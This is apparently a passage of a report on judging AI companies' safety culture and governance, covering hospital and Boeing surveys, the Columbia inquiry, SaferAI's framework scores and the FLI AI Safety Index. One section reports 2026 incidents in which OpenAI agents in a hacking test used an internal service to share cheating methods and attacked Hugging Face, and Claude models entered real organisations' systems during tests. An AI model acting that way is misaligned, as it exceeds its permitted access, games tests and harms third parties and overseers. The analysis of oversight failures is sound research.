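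Managers tend to rate safety culture more favorably than the people they manage. *The culture of safety* (Singer, Gaba and colleagues, 2003) surveyed staff at 15 California hospitals and found that about 18% of answers suggested a lack of safety culture, with front-line workers giving more of these answers than senior managers. Both groups may have answered honestly, since bad news often doesn't reach senior managers. For outsiders, then, even executives who try to be candid are a poor source on their company's safety culture. A company-wide average can also hide the gap between managers and front-line workers, which may be the survey's most useful finding.

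### Whether the score predicts accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies. Groups with higher average safety climate scores tended to have fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link), the strongest of any factor examined. The correlation between one person's view of the climate and that person's own accidents was only −0.14. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that climate scores and accidents have in common, about 15% for groups and 2% for individuals. The group correlation is stronger partly because averaging a group's answers cancels out individual moods and misreadings.

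A correlation of −0.39 is substantial by the standards of workplace psychology. But many studies in this field compare staff's current ratings of the safety climate with accidents from the past year. A worker who saw a colleague lose a finger in March will probably rate the company's safety lower in June, so the accident causes the low score. Reverse causation also makes risk officers look harmful when companies appoint them after a disaster.

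*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined separately how well safety climate scores predict later injuries and how well past injuries predict the scores. For organisation-level climate, past injuries were the better predictor. Scores still predicted later injuries, but less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. This makes sense because supervisors leave and priorities change, so a survey from January describes the company poorly by the following December.

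Underreporting can hide part of the link between safety climate and accidents. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, found that construction companies with a worse safety climate left more injuries out of their official logs. Few recorded accidents, like few hotline calls, can therefore mean that workers are afraid to report problems.

A bigger problem for AI companies is that these studies mostly count falls, cuts and burns, which are common and hurt the workers themselves. A company can be good at preventing these injuries but still bad at preventing catastrophes. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control. A climate survey at an AI company would have to ask about the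 tests, safeguards and deadlines that affect severe risks, and nobody knows how well the answers would predict a severe accident.

### What the Columbia investigators found in NASA's records

An accident investigation can examine one chain of decisions in far more detail than a survey can. The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing 82 seconds after launch, and engineers had worried about it for much of the 16-day flight.

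The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) investigated for nearly seven months, with 13 members and a staff of more than 120. They examined over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, promising witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak freely. The Board's conclusions about culture came mainly from these interviews and from records made during the flight, such as emails and meeting transcripts. It judged that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

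The records showed how the engineers' concern failed to influence decisions. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes and asked for them through several routes. A senior manager cancelled the request after finding no one with a formal requirement for them. As the Board described it, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA usually required proof that it was safe, and they needed the photographs to prove anything. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email that he showed to a colleague but never sent. In it, he called the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, and mentioned NASA's own posters telling staff to speak up about danger.

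NASA's published procedures described safety offices, a channel for concerns and a management team that was supposed to meet every day of a flight. During Columbia's flight, the team met five times, and the safety staff who attended mostly kept quiet. A questionnaire might have picked up some of the fear, but it would not have revealed the unsent email or the cancelled request, which make the Board's case persuasive.

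### What the Boeing panel learned by interviewing staff

Congress ordered the US expert panel's review of Boeing in 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, but the panel did not investigate a particular accident. According to Aerospace Testing International, the panel had 24 members, from regulators, NASA, unions, industry and Boeing itself, and started work in March 2023. Its report, published in February 2024 by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel held more than 250 interviews, had meetings at six of the company's sites, and drew on seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of internal documents.

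An outsider grading Boeing's safety documents would have given the company high marks. Its safety management system, the set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards, met national and international standards. The panel also had a message from the chief executive urging "all teammates to use their voices to speak up", quoted in ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*.

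The interviews were much less reassuring. Many employees didn't properly understand the safety procedures, which kept changing. Koenig (2024) reports that employees responsible for checking the company's planes questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Some of them do these checks on the regulator's behalf, so their silence would also have weakened government oversight. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else, much like the gap in the hospital survey. The panel wrote in its report, as quoted by NTD, that it had not found objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions.

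Both investigations needed access that companies rarely give to outsiders and staff who would talk, which is why the Board's promise of confidentiality mattered. The Boeing panel's weakness is that readers cannot tell how common the fears were. A few dozen worried people among 250 would be alarming if they all worked in the team that signs off on aircraft, and less so if they were spread across the company.

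### When AI agents broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that use software tools to work on tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that includes some tasks that may be impossible. They had turned Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages, into a message board where they shared ways to cheat. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, both independent research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

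In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several occasions on which staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong:

| Date (2026) | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and to the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
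| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, closed some holes and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led them to evidence of the attack on Hugging Face | They stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack until a week after it happened.

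OpenAI's most revealing disclosure about its organisation is that, in the first week of July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had found the board on 27 June, so for more than a week the information did not reach the people who needed it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) interprets the report as evidence of significant gaps in monitoring and governance, which seems right.

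It is harder to tell whether culture was the cause. The on-call staff may have felt pressure to keep the test running, lacked the authority to stop it, or seen so many strange but harmless alerts that this one looked ordinary. OpenAI suggests that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and OpenAI doesn't give enough detail to choose between them. It doesn't say why the advice of 27 June was given, who could have overruled it, or whether anyone objected to restarting the tests on 7 July. The Columbia investigators asked witnesses questions like these.

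OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap. It presents the report as an account of technical lessons and says a review of its processes is continuing. The outside investigation could not fill the gap either, because its scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes.

The remedies are more informative than the narrative. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June. It also says it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the new monitoring system is false. On 27 June, the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue, which is where it should have been for the Columbia engineers. An outsider could check in a year's time whether anyone has paused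 a test under the rule.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The investigation began with a search of old records. The models had internet access, although their prompts stated that they did not. According to TechSpot, Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security", and the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner.

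By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. A company that publicly corrects its account in a way that makes its product look worse gives outsiders some evidence of a healthy culture, though companies also know that such candour earns them credit.

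The new explanation is more about the models than the people around them. All four incidents happened in tests from the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed it. In its summary of the assessment, Anthropic does not explain who was responsible for checking that the tests were sealed off, or why nobody noticed the 10- to 34-hour runs while they were happening. It does say that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and it has since set requirements for outside partners and improved its monitoring. METR will investigate all four incidents and can interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it, so it could also ask about the organisation.

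More capable models will find more of the gaps that people leave, so the organisational questions will matter more, although both companies had reasons to study the models closely, since the behaviour was new and other developers needed to know about it. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The access it asks for, which includes running the models and analysing their training data, would help explain why the agents attacked, but only the people on call could explain the advice given on 27 June.

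### Whether "culture" is just a label for failure

Some sociologists object that investigators find a bad safety culture after every accident. Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, argues that talk of safety culture can draw attention away from power and conflicting interests inside an organisation. The reasoning is also circular if the accident is both the evidence for the bad culture and the thing the culture is supposed to explain. And anyone who knows that an accident happened will find warnings of it in the records. An email that looks damning after a disaster might have been one of a hundred similar emails about problems that never led to an accident.

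Columbia is a good test of the objection because foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and all of those shuttles had landed safely. A manager who treated the strike as routine was relying on that record. The Board replied that the earlier flights had been lucky, since NASA's original design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle at all, and that each safe landing had made the next strike seem more acceptable.

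I find that reply convincing but limited. The general answer to the objection is to judge decisions by what people knew when they made them.

Cancelling the request for photographs without finding out why the engineers wanted them would have been a mistake even if Columbia had landed safely. It is harder to judge the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff separately from its outcome. To do so fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts the staff handled that summer and how many turned out to be harmless.

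Evidence gathered before a failure avoids the circularity. Climate surveys still predict later injuries to some extent, which they could not do if culture were only a label. The Boeing review panel had been interviewing staff for months when a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Its work followed the earlier crashes, so it knew Boeing's reputation, but it recorded fears about retaliation without knowing that the blowout would happen.

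### Asking the staff of AI companies

Few surveys have put such questions to the staff of AI companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. This finding fits the pattern in other industries, but "AI workers" is a broad group that includes many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

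A more relevant survey comes from AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI. In 2026 it invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to take part anonymously. The questions, developed with Coventry University, cover employees' concerns, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank the companies. That may encourage people to answer, since their answers can't lower their employer's ranking, but outsiders won't learn which companies have the problems the report describes.

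Anonymity makes it difficult to know who answered. AIWI checks for impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer, but it can't make a representative sample of employees respond. Suppose a company has 4,000 staff, 200 of them respond, and 120 of those (60%) say they are afraid to raise concerns. The share of all staff who are afraid could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who didn't respond feels safe, to 98%, if all of them are afraid. Frightened people might be especially keen or especially reluctant to answer, so the 60% may be too high or too low.

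A survey's results also depend on when it was done. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. A survey from September might therefore already be out of date.

A company could solve most of these problems by letting an independent group survey all its staff every year with the same questions, and publish the response rate and separate results for managers and engineers. This would cost little and reveal no technical secrets. It would also give outsiders a record from before the next accident, which investigators usually lack.

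## Scoring companies' published safety frameworks

Outsiders can read a company's published safety framework, even though few of them can survey its staff. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In an earlier round, in July 2025, it rated risk management weak or very weak at every company it assessed, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

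### How a document becomes a score

The twelve companies scored are those that published a framework, as they had promised to do around the Seoul summit. Six others, including the French developer Mistral, had made the same promise but published nothing, so they have no score. This is a little unfair to Cohere, which did publish and came last with 8%.

SaferAI used 65 criteria in four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total score. Three groups cover how a company identifies, analyses and limits risks. The fourth covers governance, which SaferAI left out of its first ratings in 2024. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which borrowed from banking, aviation and nuclear power. Campos and two of his co-authors also worked on the scoring. SaferAI calls the result an aspirational benchmark, so a low score means that a framework is far from what these researchers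 think a dangerous industry should publish, not necessarily that it is worse than other companies' frameworks.

A company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It scored 0% if its framework did not mention the practice, 10% for a bare mention, and 50% for decent information with important gaps. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than loose ones such as "we may consider".

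One researcher gave the first scores for governance and another scored the other three groups. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind the scores, so readers can dispute any of them. But readers can't see how much the raters initially disagreed, which would have shown how much the scores depend on the rater.

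Overall scores ran from Cohere's 8% to Anthropic's 34%, with a median of 18%.

### What earned and lost marks for governance

The median score for governance alone was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. xAI, with 16%, Meta, with 15%, and Google DeepMind, with 12%, fell below the median. Cohere was last again with 7%.

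Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did much worse on the people and committees who are supposed to question that decision:

| Feature | Median score | Highest score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) | 0.8% |
| Committee that advises management | 5% | 90% (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
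| Central risk function | 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) | 0.8% |
| Risk committee of managers | 0% | 90% (G42) | 1.6% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) | 2.5% |
| Risk committee of the board | 0% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 2.5% |
| Risk culture | 10% | 75% (NVIDIA) | 0.8% |
| Speak-up culture | 5% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | 0.8% |

Anthropic was the only company to score more than 25% for a risk officer, and eight companies scored 0%. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and making sure the policy has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the protections are good enough. Microsoft scored 25% for a "Chief Responsible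 AI Officer" whose duties it did not clearly define, and Cohere scored 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist.

The 75% that SaferAI gave Anthropic for having a risk officer looks generous. The criterion requires an executive who makes sure the process works but does not own the risk, and Anthropic's officer is one of the two people who make the decision. SaferAI acknowledges that it can't tell whether the post belongs to the first line or the second, yet it counted the post under both this criterion and a different one on who owns each risk, for which it gave Anthropic 50%.

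In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Schuett places both positions at the top of the first line. So at least at that time, the officer was a senior member of the team building the models who took on the role as an additional duty, rather than someone independent who could challenge that team. SaferAI could not account for this because it scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks.

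OpenAI has the opposite arrangement. SaferAI gave it 0% for a risk officer but 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results, judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and recommends what to do next. Staff send the group one report on what the model can do and another on the planned protections. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and its framework lets them make it without the group. For that reason, SaferAI gave OpenAI only 50% for having people who can challenge management, though no company scored higher.

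OpenAI also got 90% because its board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand information from the leadership, and the board can reverse decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got the same score because it leaves final decisions to the board or a risk committee. Anthropic got 25%. Its whole board receives the reports and approves policy changes, but the company has no risk committee. It got 75% under another criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also receives the reports.

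These differences would matter to the engineer with the 65% on the hacking test. Under OpenAI's rules, the result should go to a committee, but the company's leaders would make the decision and the directors could overturn it. Under Anthropic's rules of May 2025, the result should go to two executives, who would make the decision and tell the board and the Trust before the launch. Neither company promised that an internal auditor would review how the team ran the test.

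Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, got 0% for internal audit. Microsoft got 50% for stating that its framework is subject to the company's normal governance, "including independent internal audit". It did not make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that people had followed the procedures. G42 promised internal audits of compliance with its policy and got 25%, because complying with a policy doesn't show that the policy works.

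Promises of outside audits were more common. Anthropic got 75% for promising a review about once a year, although it limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that the hacking report reached the right people, but not that the hacking test was any good.

No company described a central team that coordinates all its work on risk. NVIDIA came closest by describing teams with the authority to intervene, but it did not specify their roles.

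### What companies wrote about culture

One of SaferAI's three criteria for culture is "tone from the top", which means language showing that the company is committed to managing risk. Several companies got 50% for this, including xAI, which wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Any company could write that sentence without changing anything it does.

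The criterion for risk culture is better because it requires activities, such as training and drills. NVIDIA got 75% for interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk and running regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. Eight companies, including OpenAI, got 10% or less. SaferAI notes that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept the safety drills from the first version of its framework.

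For speak-up culture, Anthropic got 90%. It promised staff protection from retaliation, an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer if the company breaks its policy, and a route to the board for reports about the officer. It was also the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft and xAI each got 75%. xAI's promise covers staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

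OpenAI got 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. Seven companies got 10% or less according to the study's table, although its text gives the number as eight.

G42 also got 90%, which is harder to understand. In discussing the results, SaferAI quotes G42's promises of clear channels, anonymity and prompt attention to reports. None of the quoted passages mentions retaliation, and SaferAI marked OpenAI down for not mentioning it.

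These are useful for understanding a company's promises, but they fall far short of evidence about its culture. The same anonymous reporting policy could exist at a company where engineers are afraid to raise concerns and at one where they are confident doing so. The Boeing chief executive's message urging staff to speak up could have scored points in this kind of assessment, regardless of what his staff told the review panel.

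### How little each feature weighs

The appendix to the study gives the weight of every criterion, so a reader can work out how much each feature contributes to the total. Speak-up culture is a third of culture, culture is 10% of governance, and governance is 25% of the total:

1/3 × 10% × 25% ≈ 0.8%

A company with the best possible promises on speaking up would therefore score less than one point higher than an otherwise identical company with none. Having a risk officer carries the same weight, as one of six equal criteria in a group worth 20% of governance. The three culture criteria together count for 2.5%, the same as internal audit alone. Covering the main risks that researchers discuss counts for 5%, and a policy of pausing when protections fall short counts for 3.25%.

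Such small amounts can still change the ranking. Anthropic led OpenAI by about one point overall. Its 90% score for speak-up culture added 0.75 points to its total, and its 75% for a risk officer added about 0.6. It would still have led without the first but would have come second without both, so the order of the two companies doesn't mean much.

SaferAI set the weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk, and there is no accident record from which to derive better ones. A low weight for culture also makes some sense when scoring documents, because a framework is poor evidence of whether employees are afraid to speak up. Giving speak-up culture ten times the weight would mostly reward companies for describing it better.

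The low weight limits what an outsider can conclude from the total, though. A company whose managers punish everyone who brings them bad news could still score 97.5% overall, even if the raters somehow knew this and gave it 0% for all three culture criteria. A reader who wants to know about whistleblower protection should look up that criterion, read the quotations behind it and ignore the overall score.

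### Why governance has the most room to improve

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve companies for each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54% overall. It is 75% for governance, where the median score is 20%, but only 39% for analysing risk, where the median is 17%.

The researchers explain this pattern by distinguishing adoption problems from innovation problems. Introducing risk committees, risk officers and auditors is an adoption problem, because AI companies can copy them from banks, airlines and nuclear plants, which have long had them. Analysing the risk of a new model is harder and is an innovation problem, because the methods may not exist yet. No company, for instance, stated how probable a disaster of a given size would have to be before it became unacceptable.

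This is mostly convincing, but the 75% ceiling makes adoption look easier than it may be. SaferAI found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company other than the five it considers leaders in AI capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The score tables show that half of those 16 criteria are in governance, where the top scorers include G42 for its committee of managers, NVIDIA for its drills and Microsoft for its internal audit.

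SaferAI suggests that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, it is easier for a company to promise to hold back a dangerous model if it isn't about to build one. If the ceiling included only the best provisions of the five leading companies, the governance ceiling would be just over 60%. That is still three times the median and far above the ceiling for analysing risk, so the explanation still holds.

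American banks that set up a risk committee only because the law required it did not clearly become safer. An AI company that added one to raise its score would be in much the same position.

### What a good document can hide

SaferAI acknowledges that the main weakness of its method is that companies may do more or less than they promise. It gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. xAI still scored 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic's 63%, while OpenAI scored 20%. These scores rate published commitments, so they don't establish that staff at xAI found it easier to raise a concern than staff at OpenAI did.

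The error can also go the other way. In an earlier framework, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might review its decisions. In the next version, from September 2025, it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered its score for advice and challenge. The councils may have gone on meeting as before. (SaferAI's summary of the company still praises it for having them, which suggests that even careful raters had trouble keeping up with the revisions.)

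SaferAI answers that companies ought to publish these arrangements, so a framework that omits them deserves a low score whatever the company does internally. That is a good reason to criticise the document, but it doesn't help an outsider find out whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a launch.

The method also can't distinguish a good arrangement from a bad one if companies describe them equally well. A company could promise outside audits and then hire auditors who know little about AI. It could set the threshold for a dangerous hacking score so high that no model reaches it. SaferAI says judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the protections work, which it didn't have.

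Because of these limits, a company can easily raise its score without making anyone safer. If Google DeepMind copied its peers' best governance provisions into its framework and changed nothing else, its governance score would rise from 12% to 75% and its overall score from 20% to 36%. It would move from fifth place to first, ahead of Anthropic. The company might follow some of the new provisions, since staff and journalists could hold it to them. But its score would rise as soon as it published them, before it had appointed an officer or held a committee meeting.

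G42's result needs the most caution. SaferAI discloses several times that it helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third overall and second for governance. This is a problem even if the raters were unbiased, because people who know which 65 things a good framework should contain will probably include more of them when they help draft one. G42's high score may therefore mainly reflect advice from the people who designed the test. An independent team could rescore the framework in a few days, which would be worth doing.

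### What changed with version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Scores also go out of date when companies rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its framework with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. Most importantly, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its protections fell short. SaferAI points out that even the old promise had an exception. If another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

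That promise had been central to the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the reasons for the change, someone who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023 explains that one goal was to make developers prepare protections faster. If a company has said it would be unsafe to train a model without certain protections, it has a strong reason to get them ready in time.

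Anthropic's old promise to pause counted for little in SaferAI's scoring. Its policy on pausing scored 50%, which contributed 1.6 points to the company's total of 34%. Without those points, Anthropic would fall slightly behind OpenAI. If it then described a risk committee of managers as fully as G42 had, it would gain 1.4 points and move back ahead of OpenAI. A reader who followed only the total might not notice that Anthropic had given up its best-known commitment.

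Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and the policy sets rules for how outside reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews contain. These provisions all remain in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Outside review could improve on the old check of procedures if the reviewers are free to dispute Anthropic's conclusions about risk. SaferAI praised the company for explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they weakened their frameworks.

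GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, was cautiously favourable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving promises in place that the company won't follow. GovAI values the roadmap and the reports but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

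GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worth little, but the new policy, though it gives outsiders more to read, removes a promise they could check. Under the old policy, they could have shown that Anthropic had broken that promise if it had carried on without adequate protections and without invoking the exception for competitors. Even so, Anthropic again earned the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly for relatively strong transparency and a comparatively established safety framework.

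## Grades from expert panels and company questionnaires

A safety framework leaves out much of what an engineer would want to know before reporting a bad result, such as what her contract forbids and how the company treated the last person who complained. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of this. For its Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected policies, court cases and news reports on nine companies, sent each one a questionnaire, and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies.

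### How the panel reaches a grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The four in the governance and accountability domain cover a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Risk officers, board committees and internal audit are in a different domain, safety frameworks. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount about whistleblowing from a high governance grade, but very little about whether anyone at the company can stop a launch.

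The institute's staff scored the quality of each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. Most of the items come from international standards, such as the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and a few are specific to AI. The panel received these scores with the rest of the evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

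The reviewers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, using a written scale on which a B in governance means defined roles with minor gaps and an F means "absent or nominal" governance. The criteria within a domain had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided how to weigh a good policy against a bad record. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades for an overall grade.

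This freedom lets a reviewer mark down a company that ignores its own policy, which SaferAI's method of scoring documents can't do. But it makes the grades hard to interpret, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose two reviewers grade a company that has a decent policy and a history of retaliation, and the company gets a D. An outsider can't tell whether both reviewers gave it a D, or one gave it a C for the policy and the other an F for the history.

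### Governance grades since 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, used the same four governance indicators, so the two editions are easy to compare:

| Company | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 | Policy score out of 10, December 2025 | Policy score out of 10, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | 4.7 | 5.7 |
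| OpenAI | C+ | C | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| xAI | D | F | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | D | F | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | not included | F | not included | 0.5 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have almost the same policy score but very different grades, so the difference must come from the other three indicators. Anthropic has published a policy and Google DeepMind has not. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust that can eventually choose most of its directors, while Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary for-profit company.

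Meta's policy score more than doubled, but its grade rose only from D to D+. Reviewers said its record did not match its policy, mainly because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. OpenAI's grade fell even though its policy score rose. The reviewers mentioned its dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content, although OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination.

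The drops in grade at the bottom of the table are harder to explain. DeepSeek fell a whole letter, although both editions describe it as an ordinary for-profit company with no public whistleblowing policy and a policy score of zero. The same is true of Z.ai, a Chinese developer. One possible reason is that two of the eight reviewers from December left the panel and Trager joined. The remaining reviewers may also have become stricter. An outsider shouldn't conclude from the lower grade that DeepSeek treats its staff worse than it did in December.

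xAI's fall has more behind it. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, although it had answered the previous one.

Overall grades don't show most of these changes. Anthropic scored 2.64 out of 4.3 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. By July 2026, it had published a whistleblowing policy and dropped its promise to pause.

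### What companies say about reporting a concern

The questionnaire had 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies returned it in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Only three gave new answers on whistleblowing. Google DeepMind and Z.ai ticked a box for "no changes since last year", and Z.ai had declined to answer the whistleblowing questions the year before.

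**Published policies.** OpenAI has a public Raising Concerns Policy, which it updated in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in 2026 on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its broader whistleblowing policy, which covers breaches of the law and other company rules, is still internal. Meta keeps its policy private but publishes a summary in its code of conduct. Google's code of conduct is public and forbids retaliation, but it refers to internal policies that outsiders can't read. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report to a compliance officer, and Mistral says it has a formal policy. Neither company has published its policy. The institute found nothing from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

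**Channels and anonymity.** OpenAI lets staff report to the board, the legal department, human resources or an outside hotline, and says it has technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. Anthropic was the only company to get full marks in 2026 for letting an investigator and an anonymous reporter write to each other. This helps with technical concerns, because a report such as "the hacking test is too easy" will leave the investigator with questions for the reporter. Google DeepMind described an anonymous channel with technical protections in its 2025 answers, which the institute still relies on. xAI said it accepted anonymous reports but specified no measures to protect reporters' identities.

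Meta is developing a separate procedure for reports about breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff will be able to use it anonymously, but every report will eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. An engineer worried about a launch that this officer wants might reasonably hesitate to report it.

**Protection from retaliation.** Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its policy explicitly bans seven forms of retaliation, including dismissal, exclusion from meetings and blacklisting within the industry. OpenAI answered that its policy bans retaliation in general and that the law already defines what this includes. Its list of protected people includes contractors and suppliers but leaves out former employees, a group that has included some of the industry's most prominent critics. Anthropic said that none of its agreements could deter people from disclosing safety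 concerns. OpenAI said it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree, but that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures.

In 2025 OpenAI had no deadlines for responding to employees' reports. It now promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within 30. This is an improvement, since an employee who hears nothing for three months may conclude that the report was ignored. But all nine companies scored zero on five of the 29 items, including watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, measuring whether the system works, and having an outsider certify it.

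### The campaign to publish the policies

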